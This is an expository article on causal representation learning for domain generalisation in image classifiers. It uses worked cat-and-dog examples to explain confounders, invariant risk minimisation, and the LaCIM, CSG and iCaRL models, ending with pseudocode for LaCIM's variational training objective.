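# Latent confounders and causal representation learning for domain generalisation in image classifiers

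## Why image classifiers fail when the context changes

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". The network learns from labelled examples, and anything in them that helps to predict the label can become part of its decision rule, whether or not it belongs to the object. For example, a network trained on thousands of pictures of dogs on grass may treat grass as evidence of a dog and then fail to recognise a dog in the snow.

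Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that tries to make classifiers work in settings missing from their training data. One approach, causal representation learning, models the hidden causes of an image so that the classifier can predict from those that determine the label, such as the animal's build, and ignore those that merely accompany it, such as the ground. The animal and the ground go together in the data because of a latent confounder, which is an unrecorded circumstance such as the weather on the day of the photograph.

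### How much classifiers depend on context

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore, but not cow. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A network trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from other sites in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%. However, the error rate at new sites rose from 2.2 to 2.5 times the rate at the training sites, so distant scenery cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also change from site to site.

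Current networks still depend on background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 other backgrounds, ranked by how little the object's class resembles the class that was originally there. All 35 networks they tested lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched backgrounds. Because pasting can itself cause errors, the fair comparison is between pasted pictures. *Noise or Signal* (2020) had already used this control, comparing random backgrounds with backgrounds from the object's own class. Bersch and colleagues also tested six representative networks on the backgrounds alone, with the object painted out. The networks identified the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among a thousand classes.

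Some of their other results show that the effect is limited. Placing the object on a plain black, white or noise background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph, so these networks recognise an object mostly by the object itself and use the context as a supplement. The smooth decline also depends on how resemblance between classes is measured. Bersch and colleagues used representations from trained classifiers, and distances from the WordNet taxonomy gave a curve of a different shape.

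Training on captions does not remove the problem. CLIP, a widely used network trained to match 400 million images with their texts, also performed worse when the context changed. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), railway tracks strongly bias CLIP towards answering "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object in the picture is unrelated.

### Training in some environments, predicting in another

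An environment, often called a "domain", is a source of data with its own distribution of images and labels, such as a particular camera, hospital or photographer. Distribution shift is a difference in this distribution between the training environments and the one where the classifier has to work. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish covariate shift, a change in the distribution of images, from concept shift, a change in the probability of a label given an image. A change of context can cause both.

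In domain generalisation, the algorithm receives labelled data from the training environments and no data from the test environment. Domain adaptation is easier because the algorithm also sees unlabelled test images during training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) and the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) both make this distinction. Without test data, a method for domain generalisation has to assume that something stays the same across environments, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume.

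The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training examples and picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and ℓ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. This works well if future images come from the same distribution as the training images. If they do not, ERM cannot distinguish a lasting correlation from a spurious one, in which the relationship between a feature and the label varies from one environment to another. In a medical example from Zhang and colleagues, photographs of skin lesions with a ruler in them more often showed malignant lesions, and a network came to associate rulers with malignancy.

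### Cats, dogs, grass and snow

*Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts* (Sun, Wu et al., 2021) uses an example of cats and dogs photographed on grass or snow. Some invented numbers show why empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fails on it. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in every environment. The context agrees with the label (dog on grass, cat on snow) in 95% of pictures in the first training environment, 85% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment. The network can also use the animal's visible shape, which gives the right answer 80% of the time in every environment, with errors unrelated to the ground.

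When the training environments are pooled in equal parts, the context indicates the correct class 90% of the time and the shape 80% of the time. When the two cues agree, the classifier predicts the class they both indicate. When they conflict, as with a dog-like shape on snow, only one can be right. The animal is a dog if the shape is right and the context wrong, which has weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. It is a cat if the shape is wrong and the context right, which has weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of a cat is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. The same calculation applies to a cat-like shape on grass, so the most accurate classifier on the pooled data follows the context whenever the cues conflict, and the shape never changes its prediction.

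| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when following the context | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| Accuracy when following the shape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| How often the context is right when the cues disagree | 83% | 59% | 3% |

More data from these two environments would not help, since following the context is already the best possible rule for them. The context can be distinguished from the shape because its reliability changes from 95% to 85% between the environments, while the shape's reliability stays the same. Pooling the pictures discards this clue by removing the record of which environment each one came from. Domain adaptation would have a further clue that requires no labels, since shape and ground indicate the same animal in 74% of the training pictures but in 26% of the test pictures.

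### Confounders and interventions

A correlation alone does not explain why dogs and grass go together or when they will come apart. For that one needs a structural causal model: a list of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some independent noise. For the first training environment the list could be:

- weather ← sunny morning or snowy evening, with equal probability
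- ground ← grass on a sunny morning, snow on a snowy evening
- animal ← a dog with probability 95% on a sunny morning and 5% on a snowy evening, otherwise a cat
- label ← the animal
- visible shape ← that of the animal in 80% of pictures, that of the other species in the rest

The arrows run from cause to effect. The equations for the second and test photographers are the same except that the line for the animal has 85% and 15% for the second photographer, and 10% and 90% for the test photographer. Weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes animal and ground correlate although neither affects the other. It is also latent, meaning that nobody recorded it. The animal and the ground are latent too, because the data set holds only pixel values and labels.

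An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a coin toss, instead of the weather, decides whether each animal stands on grass or snow. The labels stay the same, but the accuracy of a classifier that relies on context drops to 50%, while one that relies on shape stays at 80%. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, stress that a true intervention has to happen in the world before the photograph is taken. In their example, the confounder is the country where the photograph is taken, so someone would have to take a cow into a desert. That is rarely feasible, so most methods use the differences that already exist between environments.

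### Looking for what stays the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned such differences into a method called invariant causal prediction. Given all of its direct causes, a target variable has the same distribution in every environment, provided that no intervention acts on the target itself. The method therefore tests, for every subset of the measured variables, whether the target has the same distribution in all environments given that subset. It discards the subsets that fail and reports the variables common to all that remain. If ground and visible shape had been recorded as variables, ground would fail (grass means a dog in 95% of cases in one environment and 85% in the other), ground and shape together would fail, and shape would pass. The empty set would also pass, since half the animals are dogs in both environments. The passing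 sets would then have no variable in common, so the method would report nothing. It is deliberately this cautious in order to control the probability of naming a false cause. The paper mainly treats cases in which no hidden variable influences the target, and the weather violates that condition.

Photographs pose a more basic obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and no fixed subset of them represents the animal in every picture, since the central pixel may show fur in one and snow in the next. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that causal relationships hold between the objects photographed, not between pixels. Sun and colleagues also reject pixels as causes of the label. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with a small model in which each observed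 number mixes one causal and one non-causal variable. Searching through subsets of these numbers fails because every subset contains some of both.

One can object that people label pictures by looking at them, so the pixels, taken together, do cause the label. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection and conclude that, if so, ERM has a good chance of success, given enough varied data and a large enough network. The search through subsets still would not work, though, because on this view the cause is the whole picture.

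Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the choice of variables with a learned representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w on top of it. IRM minimises the summed risk Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e, under the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment. In the example, features that encode the ground violate this condition because the best estimate of "dog, given grass" is 95% in one environment and 85% in the other. Features that encode the shape meet it because the best estimate of "dog" given the shape is 80% in both. The condition rules out the ground features only if the classifier outputs probabilities. If it output only a label, "dog if grass" would be the best rule based on the ground in both environments, and the ground features would meet the condition. Solving the problem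 exactly requires one optimisation inside another, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ERM loss. The penalty grows as a fixed classifier departs from the optimum in each environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) against standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on handwritten digits labelled low or high. They flipped a quarter of the labels and coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A perfect classifier using only the digit's shape would score 75%. Their guarantee covers only linear models, and later results have been mixed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that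 generalises worse. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ERM.

In this example, the visible shape passes the IRM test only because cats and dogs are equally common in both environments. If 70% of the animals in one environment were dogs, 90% of the animals with a dog-like shape there would be dogs, and the shape would fail the test too. Only the relation between the label and the animal itself holds whatever the photographer does. The animal itself is hidden, which is a reason to model the hidden variables explicitly.

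### Variational autoencoders

The usual tool for that is the variational autoencoder, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced. It models an image x as generated from a short list of hidden numbers h. The model draws h from a simple distribution p(h), the prior, and a neural network called the decoder maps h to a distribution over images, p(x | h). Ideally, training would maximise log p(x) for the training images, where p(x) = ∫ p(x | h) p(h) dh. The integral covers every possible h, so trying only ten values for each of 32 hidden numbers would take 10³² runs of the decoder per image.

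Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, explain the way round this. A second network, the encoder, looks at the image and proposes a distribution q(h | x) over the hidden numbers likely to have produced it. For any h, p(x) equals p(x, h) / p(h | x). Take logarithms, average over the values of h that the encoder proposes, then add and subtract log q(h | x), and the result is

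log p(x) = E[log p(x, h) − log q(h | x)] + KL(q(h | x) ‖ p(h | x)),

where E denotes that average. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's proposal lies from the true distribution of h given x, and it is never negative. The first term therefore cannot exceed log p(x). Its name is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and one can estimate it from a few samples. It also equals E[log p(x | h)] − KL(q(h | x) ‖ p(h)), a reward for reconstructing the image minus a charge for straying from the prior.

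In a toy example of the bound, h is just the animal, dog or cat with equal prior probability, and x is a dog-like shape, which has probability 0.8 if the animal is a dog and 0.2 if it is a cat. Then p(x) = 0.5 and log p(x) = −0.69. An encoder that assigns probability 0.5 to each animal gives an ELBO of −0.92. An encoder that assigns 0.8 to dog and 0.2 to cat, the correct posterior, gives −0.69, which equals log p(x).

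When h is continuous, each training step begins with the encoder computing a mean μ and a spread σ for each picture in a small batch. The program then draws random noise ε and sets h = μ + σε, and the decoder computes how probable the picture is given h. An optimiser then adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO. Because the randomness is confined to ε, gradients can pass through h back to the encoder.

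A standard variational autoencoder doesn't use labels or environments, and its prior is the same for every picture. Lu and colleagues note that such a model isn't guaranteed to recover the true hidden variables. It may fit the photographs well even if each variable it learns mixes information about the animal with information about the ground.

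## The causal graph: a causal factor, a spurious factor and a hidden confounder

The toy model of cats and dogs is a special case of the Latent Causal Invariance Model (LaCIM), a graph that Sun and colleagues build in three steps.

The causal graph includes two hidden factors. The causal factor, s, consists of the features that determine the label, such as the animal's shape and contour. The spurious factor, z, consists of the other features that affect the image, such as background, viewpoint and lighting. Arrows run from both s and z to the image x, but only s has an arrow to the label y. In the toy model, s is the animal and z is the ground.

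In their graph, s and z are correlated because an unobserved confounder c, such as the time of day or the weather, has an arrow to each of them.

The last variable in the graph is the environment, e, which has arrows to c, s and z but none to x or y. In the example, e stands for the person who collected the pictures, who may usually go out on sunny mornings or on snowy evenings. The environment can therefore change how often each kind of weather occurs, and which animals and ground appear in a given kind of weather. The learning algorithm needs a number identifying the source of each picture, but no description of how the sources differ.

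The complete set of arrows is:

- e → c, e → s and e → z
- c → s and c → z
- s → x and z → x
- s → y

### Which distributions stay the same

In a graph like this, the joint distribution is a product with one term for each variable given its direct causes:

pᵉ(c, s, z, x, y) = pᵉ(c) · pᵉ(s | c) · pᵉ(z | c) · p(x | s, z) · p(y | s).

The superscript marks the terms that can differ between environments, and the last two terms have no superscript. The label comes from an equation y ← f(s, ε), where the noise ε is independent of everything upstream and has the same distribution in every environment. Once s is fixed, only the noise can vary, so p(y | s) is the same in every environment. By the same reasoning, so is p(x | s, z). Sun and colleagues state these two results as a proposition and call them causal invariance and generative invariance.

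A classifier receives x, however, and has to work back to s. Its best prediction is

pᵉ(y | x) = ∫∫ p(y | s) pᵉ(s, z | x) ds dz, where pᵉ(s, z | x) = p(x | s, z) pᵉ(s, z) / pᵉ(x).

The second formula contains the prior pᵉ(s, z), which changes with the environment. Suppose a picture shows a dog-like shape on snow. For every photographer, a dog produces such a shape with probability 0.8 and a cat with probability 0.2. But dogs make up 5% of the animals on snow for the first photographer, 15% for the second and 90% for the test photographer. The probability that the animal is a dog is therefore 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 17%, for the first photographer. The same calculation gives 41% for the second and 97% for the test photographer.

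In that example, the photographers differ in which animals they meet in a given kind of weather. A change in the weather alone can also alter how often an animal on grass is a dog. Suppose the animals follow the weather as they do for the first photographer, but there is grass on only 90% of sunny mornings and 10% of snowy evenings. If nine in ten outings are on sunny mornings, an animal on grass is a dog 94% of the time. If one in ten is, the figure is 50%.

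The prior matters only when the image is ambiguous, meaning that more than one pair of values (s, z) could have produced it. If only one pair could have, Bayes' rule gives that pair all the probability under any prior that allows it. Liu, Sun and colleagues propose a closely related model, the Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, and illustrate the ambiguous case with a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5. The formula therefore does not explain why a trained network might miss a cow standing in plain view on a beach, which the ideal classifier would recognise in any environment. The network may miss it because cows on beaches were so rare in its training data that a rule based on pasture fitted almost as well as one based on the cow.

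### The path from the background to the label

The ground predicts the label because of the path z ← c → s → y. Two variables are associated along such a path unless we condition on a variable between them. Conditioning on either the weather, c, or the animal, s, would close the path, but neither is in the data set.

*Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, expresses the difference between s and z in terms of interventions. The notation do(s) means that s is set by hand instead of observed. In the paper's graph, p(y | do(s)) = p(y | s), since nothing affects both s and y. The corresponding equation does not hold for z. In the toy model, an animal that the first photographer finds on grass has a 95% probability of being a dog, but the probability is 50% when a coin toss decides the ground.

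Another path, z → x ← s → y, is closed until the image x is observed. A pale patch in a photograph may be white fur or snow, and learning that it is snow makes white fur less likely. The background would therefore still matter to a classifier even if the confounder were removed. Liu and colleagues point out that s and the background become dependent once x is known, even if they were independent before, so inferring s from x still depends on how common each background is.

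All of this assumes that p(x | s, z) and p(y | s) are stable. Sun and colleagues argue from physical law that shape, colour and light combine into an image in the same way everywhere. That is persuasive for the image as long as z includes the camera, and Liu and colleagues accept that the hidden factors must cover everything that changes. It is less persuasive for the label, because p(y | s) differs between two hospitals that use different thresholds for diagnosing a disease. Lu and colleagues, who propose invariant Causal Representation Learning (iCaRL), require only the average of y given its causes to be stable, so the amount of noise may vary. This condition is no weaker for class labels, because the average of a label coded 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1.

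### Three uses of the term "latent confounder"

Papers in this field use "confounder" for three different variables. In LaCIM it is c, the common cause of the causal factor s and the spurious factor z. A change in c affects the label only through s, so a classifier given s does not need c to predict the label.

The causal factor s is itself a hidden common cause of the image and the label. Lu and colleagues base their account of machine learning on this relation. Their "Agnostic Hypothesis" is that some hidden causal factors, which they call Nature Variables, affect both the input and the outcome. In this account, the image is nature's representation of these variables and the label is the human representation. The classifier should look for this kind of confounder, because without it the image would carry no information about the label.

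The most troublesome kind of confounder is an unobserved variable that affects the input and also directly affects the label. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting disease from age, gender and diet at several health centres, where socio-economic factors influence both the recorded attributes and the disease. If two patients with the same record face different risks because one is poorer, the best prediction from the record depends on the proportion of the centre's patients who are poor. No function of the record then has a stable relation to the disease, so a method has to estimate the mix of patients at the new centre. LaCIM excludes this case because c has no arrow to y. One could make the example fit LaCIM's graph by counting poverty as part of s, but then the classifier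 would have to infer poverty from the input.

### Does the image cause the label?

LaCIM has no arrow between image and label in either direction. Other researchers draw one, and they disagree about which way it points.

Arjovsky and colleagues considered the argument for an arrow from image to label, which is that people usually annotate pictures by looking at them. If so, p(y | x) should be stable. Lu and colleagues object that the mapping learned by networks is often unstable across environments and easy to fool with small changes to the pixels. But this is evidence about networks, and the human annotator's mapping may be perfectly stable even if the network has learned a poor copy of it from limited data.

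The case for an arrow from label to image is strongest in medicine. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, use the example of a screening programme in 11 clinics in Thailand for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages blood vessels in the eye. The disease changes the retina, and the photograph shows the retina along with the effects of lighting, camera wear and eye drops. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that if everything in the input is an effect of the label, a method that predicts only from the label's causes has nothing to use. Methods that look for direct causes guard against interventions on any variable except the label. Jiang and Veitch avoid this problem by letting only the distribution of the confounder vary, so that damaged vessels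 remain dependable evidence of disease.

Lu and colleagues also give an indirect argument for this direction. If images caused labels, and the two mechanisms were independent, unlabelled images would carry no information about p(y | x). In practice, adding unlabelled images to the training data often improves a classifier, which is evidence against an arrow from image to label. It does not favour an arrow from label to image over a common cause, however, because with a common cause p(y | x) depends on the distribution of s, and unlabelled images carry information about that distribution too.

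Liu and colleagues use imagined interventions to argue that an image and its label have a common cause, the scene, and that neither causes the other. In their example, a photographer takes a picture of a scene and labels it. If a sensor in the camera breaks, the image changes but the label doesn't. If the photographer is distracted and writes the wrong label, the image doesn't change. If the object in the scene is replaced, both change. Sun and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a clinician records a patient's disease status while performing the ultrasound scan.

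The test's result holds for that photographer, but not for someone who labels photographs online. That person has never seen the scene and can't name the animal if a broken sensor has blotted it out, so there is an arrow from image to label. This does little harm to LaCIM as long as the pictures are clear, since the annotator will read s from the image correctly. When the pictures are unclear, the label depends on the particular image as well as on s.

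Part of the disagreement is over what y stands for. Liu and colleagues use it for the recorded diagnosis, while Wang and Veitch use it for the patient's true condition. Changing the record in a hospital database would not change the patient's retina, but removing the disease would. In LaCIM's terms, the true condition could be s and the recorded diagnosis y. Lu and colleagues reconcile the positions in a similar way, arguing that when labelling errors are rare, the label can stand in for the hidden factors, and the common-cause graph reduces to one in which the label causes the image.

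Lu and colleagues' own argument for a common cause is weaker. They claim that changing the image changes the label and that changing the label changes the image. Since two things cannot cause each other, they conclude that something hidden must cause both. Liu and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that changing either one leaves the other unchanged, which is what a common cause implies.

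### How the graphs of LaCIM, CSG and iCaRL differ

In all three models, hidden factors generate the image and some of them determine the label. The models differ in how they connect the remaining factors.

| | LaCIM | CSG | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that do not cause the label | z, the context | v, the "variation" factor | any hidden factor that is not a direct cause of the label |
| Link between these and the causal factor | an unobserved confounder c | a correlation with no stated cause | arrows among the hidden factors, in any acyclic pattern |
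| Can the label affect the image? | no | no | yes, through a hidden factor |
| What is stable | p(x \| s, z) and p(y \| s) | p(x \| s, v) and p(y \| s) | the image given all hidden factors, and the label given its direct causes |

Liu and colleagues leave the link between s and v undirected because neither causes the other. Desks tend to stand in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but moving a desk into a bedroom doesn't turn the room into a workspace or the desk into a bed. Although v has no bearing on the label, Liu and colleagues model it explicitly because otherwise the correlation would carry information about the room into s. CSG needs no environment variable, since the prior p(s, v) differs between environments, and it was designed for training on a single environment.

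One of Lu and colleagues' two criticisms of LaCIM is that it leaves out features that the label affects. In the coloured digits, which Lu and colleagues also used, the colour follows the label after the random flips, so it carries information about the label that the shape of the digit lacks. With the shape as s and the colour as z, LaCIM cannot reproduce such data, because in its graph z adds nothing about y once s is known. A model with that graph can fit the data better by moving the colour into s, where it does not belong. Real data can contain the same pattern. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2023) gives a graph for hospital images in which the label affects the style of the picture, for instance because doctors mark positive cases more often.

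Lu and colleagues' other criticism is that LaCIM treats s and z as independent within each environment. This criticism does not fit LaCIM's graph, in which c correlates s and z even in the pictures of a single photographer. It may apply better to Sun and colleagues' fitting method, which Lu and colleagues say treats all the hidden components as independent once the environment is known.

iCaRL's graph has a restriction of its own. For simplicity, Lu and colleagues assume that there are no unobserved confounders among the hidden factors, the label, the image and the environment. The weather can still make dogs and grass go together, but only if it counts as one of the hidden factors that generate the image, or as part of the environment. A confounder like c, which leaves no trace in the picture except through s and z, has no place in the model.

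### Three structures and the independences they require

The direction of the arrows also decides which statistical test a good feature should pass. Wang and Veitch consider shifts in which a hidden factor influences the input but not the label, an unobserved confounder links that factor to the label, and only the confounder's distribution changes. They prove that the causal graph must then belong to one of three families. Each has its own condition on φ(x), the features that a method extracts from the input:

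- Anti-causal: the label causes the features, as with retinopathy. The features have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same label, so φ(x) is independent of e given y.
- Confounded-descendant: some of the features cause the label, as when a set of medical tests includes measurements of a disease's causes. The label has the same distribution in every environment given those features, so y is independent of e given φ(x).
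- Confounded-outcome: the features affect the label, and so does the confounder. In Wang and Veitch's example, the label is whether a reader found a product review helpful, and more cheerful people write and judge the reviews of some products than of others. Only the overall distribution of the features is stable, so φ(x) is independent of e.

Invented numbers for two environments illustrate how much these conditions differ. Suppose damaged vessels appear in 90% of patients with retinopathy and 10% of those without it, and the disease affects 10% of patients at one clinic and 50% at another. Suppose 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop a lung disease, and 20% of patients smoke at one clinic and 60% at the other. Finally, suppose half of all reviews are informative, and readers find 80% of the informative book reviews and 40% of the rest helpful, compared with 60% and 20% for electronics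 reviews.

| | Damaged vessels (anti-causal) | Smoking (confounded-descendant) | Informative review (confounded-outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the feature among positive cases | 90% and 90% | 50% and 86% | 67% and 75% |
| Frequency of the positive label given the feature | 50% and 90% | 40% and 40% | 80% and 60% |
| Frequency of the feature overall | 18% and 50% | 20% and 60% | 50% and 50% |

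Each feature satisfies one of the three conditions and fails the other two. A method that required the label to have a stable distribution given the features, as invariant risk minimisation in effect does, would reject damaged vessels, the best evidence of retinopathy in the image. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, describe the reverse mistake, in which a method requires φ(x) to be independent of e given y when the feature causes the label, and so has to discard the signal it needs. They propose using the data to choose among the three conditions, arguing that only the right one is compatible with good predictions.

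LaCIM's stable p(y | s) has the form of the confounded-descendant condition. If we apply the model to retinopathy, s can't be damaged vessels with y as the disease, because the probability of disease given damage is 50% at one clinic and 90% at the other. Instead, s has to be the disease and y the recorded diagnosis. The damage is then part of the image, and inferring the disease from it again requires a prior that differs between clinics.

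### Hard cases for the split

The division between s and z depends on the task. Sun and colleagues list texture, along with contour, as part of the causal factor. That seems right for photographs of wild animals, because stripes help distinguish a zebra from a horse. But a sketch of an elephant has no skin texture and is still labelled "elephant", so in a collection of photographs and sketches, texture varies with the style of the picture and fits better in z. Colour was spurious in the digits, but Wang and Veitch note that changing the colour of a bird in a picture may change its species.

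An intervention does not settle whether shape or texture causes y either, because the result depends on what y is. If y is the true species, no visible feature causes it. Painting stripes on a horse does not make it a zebra, and a dog groomed to look like a sheep is still a dog, so texture and shape are only evidence of the species. If y is the word that an annotator writes down after seeing the animal, both may be causes.

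Sometimes the label depends on the setting. In Liu and colleagues' example, the task is to name the furniture, but if it were to name the room, the room would be s and the desk would be part of the variation. A label such as "hospital bed" requires both a bed and a hospital, so both belong in s, and a classifier that ignored the room would make errors even in familiar environments. If the setting instead affects only which object is present, p(y | s) remains stable. For example, a desert is part of the reason a camel is present, but once the animal is known to be a camel, the desert adds nothing to the label.

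A feature can also be both a cause of the label and part of the context. In skin cancer diagnosis, a patient's skin tone affects the risk, alters the whole photograph and varies between hospitals. By LaCIM's definition, skin tone belongs in s because it has an arrow to the label. A method that removed everything that varies between hospitals would remove skin tone too.

Finally, some details of a picture depend on the object and the context together. A dog pants in hot weather, so a hanging tongue is good evidence of a dog but rarely appears in the snow. Wang and Veitch call a spurious factor "purely spurious" when no such details exist, that is, when the factor and the part of the input it does not affect together contain all the information about the label. If such details do exist, a classifier that must not respond to the weather has to ignore the tongue. A generative model like LaCIM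 can in principle still use it, because p(x | s, z) describes what a dog looks like on a hot day.

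## Training the encoder and decoder with environment-dependent priors

Any method based on this causal graph must learn p(x | s, z) and p(y | s) from images and labels alone. LaCIM, CSG and iCaRL all do this with variational autoencoders. They differ mainly in what the prior over the hidden factors depends on and in how they use the label during training.

### Two earlier models

DIVA, the Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoder of 2019, divides the latent variables into three groups: one for the environment, one for the label and one for everything else. According to Sun and colleagues, who used DIVA as a baseline, the environment group has a prior that depends on the environment e, and the label group has one that depends on the label y. They describe three encoders that infer the groups from the image and one decoder that reconstructs the image from all three groups.

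The groups are independent given e and y. Liu and colleagues call this kind of independence assumption unrealistic, because objects and backgrounds are usually correlated. In the cats and dogs example, the ground doesn't fit naturally into any of DIVA's groups. It varies within each photographer's pictures, so it is not a property of the environment, and it is correlated with the label but does not determine it. The label group could easily end up encoding the ground.

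The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a prior that depends on an extra observed variable u, such as the environment. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, the prior over the hidden numbers h is

p(h | u) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(hᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(hᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)].

Each Tᵢⱼ is a function of a single hidden number hᵢ, such as hᵢ itself or hᵢ². A neural network computes the weights λᵢⱼ from u, Qᵢ is a base function, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the functions are hᵢ and hᵢ² and Qᵢ is constant, the prior is a Gaussian whose mean and variance change with u. Because the formula is a product over i, the hidden numbers are independent once u is known. The prior's dependence on u allows the iVAE to recover the true hidden numbers under certain conditions, but the model does not separate the hidden numbers that cause a label from the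 others.

### Deriving LaCIM's objective

LaCIM in effect takes the environment as u and adds a label predictor that sees only some of the hidden numbers. Sun and colleagues do not give the confounder c a network of its own. Averaging over its values leaves one prior p(s, z | e) for each environment, and the joint distribution becomes

p(x, y, s, z | e) = p(x | s, z) p(y | s) p(s, z | e).

Training should make log p(x, y | e) as large as possible, but that requires an integral over all values of s and z. As in an ordinary variational autoencoder, an encoder provides a lower bound. It can use both the image and the label, since both are known during training:

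log p(x, y | e) ≥ E[log p(x | s, z) + log p(y | s) + log p(s, z | e) − log q(s, z | x, y, e)],

where E averages over values of s and z drawn from the encoder.

An encoder that needs the label is of little use for predicting it. The causal graph offers a way out. Once s is known, the label depends on nothing else, so Bayes' rule gives the true posterior as

p(s, z | x, y, e) = p(s, z | x, e) p(y | s) / p(y | x, e).

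Sun and colleagues give the encoder the same form. A network computes q(s, z | x, e) from the image, and the label predictor supplies the rest:

q(s, z | x, y, e) = q(s, z | x, e) p(y | s) / q(y | x, e), where q(y | x, e) = ∫ q(s | x, e) p(y | s) ds.

When we substitute this into the bound, p(y | s) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving

log q(y | x, e) + E[ (p(y | s) / q(y | x, e)) · log( p(x | s, z) p(s, z | e) / q(s, z | x, e) ) ],

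where the average is now over q(s, z | x, e). The first term rewards correct classification. The second is an ELBO for the image in which each sample of s and z has a weight, and samples that agree with the label weigh more. If the encoder is exact, the two terms equal log p(y | x, e) and log p(x | e), which add up to log p(x, y | e).

Suppose the first photographer mislabels 10% of animals and photographs a dog-like shape on snow. Given the image alone, the probability that the animal is a dog is 17%. The probability of the label "dog" is therefore 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.1 = 0.24. If the label is "dog", samples in which the animal is a dog get a weight of 0.9 / 0.24 = 3.8, and samples in which it is a cat get 0.1 / 0.24 = 0.42. This weighting raises the probability of a dog to 65%, which is the correct probability given both the image and the label.

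The objective ties s to the animal and z to the ground only through the label predictor, which takes s but not z as input. If s held the ground instead, the predictor would have to use a single probability of "dog, given grass" for both photographers, about 90%, although the true figures are 95% and 85%. The model would then fit both environments slightly less well, losing about 0.014 nats (units of natural logarithm) per picture on average.

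### Shared and environment-specific parts

The decoder and the label predictor have the same parameters in every environment, because the causal graph implies that p(x | s, z) and p(y | s) do not change. The prior changes, so it takes the environment index as an input. The encoder also takes the index, because it approximates a posterior that depends on the prior.

The index is a list with one entry per training environment, with a 1 for the current environment and 0 for the others. For coloured digits, Sun and colleagues pass every image through the same four convolutional blocks and then through a branch specific to its environment. The branch outputs means and variances for 32 numbers in s and 32 in z. The number of parameters grows with the number of environments, so the network for cats and dogs has 18.25 million with 8 environments and 19.70 million with 14. An image from a new environment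 has no branch, so at test time LaCIM uses the decoder to search for s and z.

The loss for one environment is its average lower bound with the sign reversed. The total loss is the plain sum of these losses, so a small environment counts as much as a large one. In pseudocode, with K samples per image:

```
initialise decoder p(x | s, z), label predictor p(y | s),
           prior p(s, z | e), encoder q(s, z | x, e)
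repeat until the loss stops falling:
    loss = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw a batch of labelled images (x, y) from e
        for each (x, y) in the batch:
            mu, sigma = encoder(x, e)
            for k = 1 to K:
                draw noise eps from a standard Gaussian
                (s, z) = mu + sigma * eps
                a[k] = p(y | s)
                b[k] = log p(x | s, z) + log p(s, z | e) - log q(s, z | x, e)
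            qy = average of a[k] over k
            bound = log qy + average of (a[k] / qy) * b[k] over k
            loss = loss - bound / batch size
    adjust all four networks by one gradient step to reduce the loss
```
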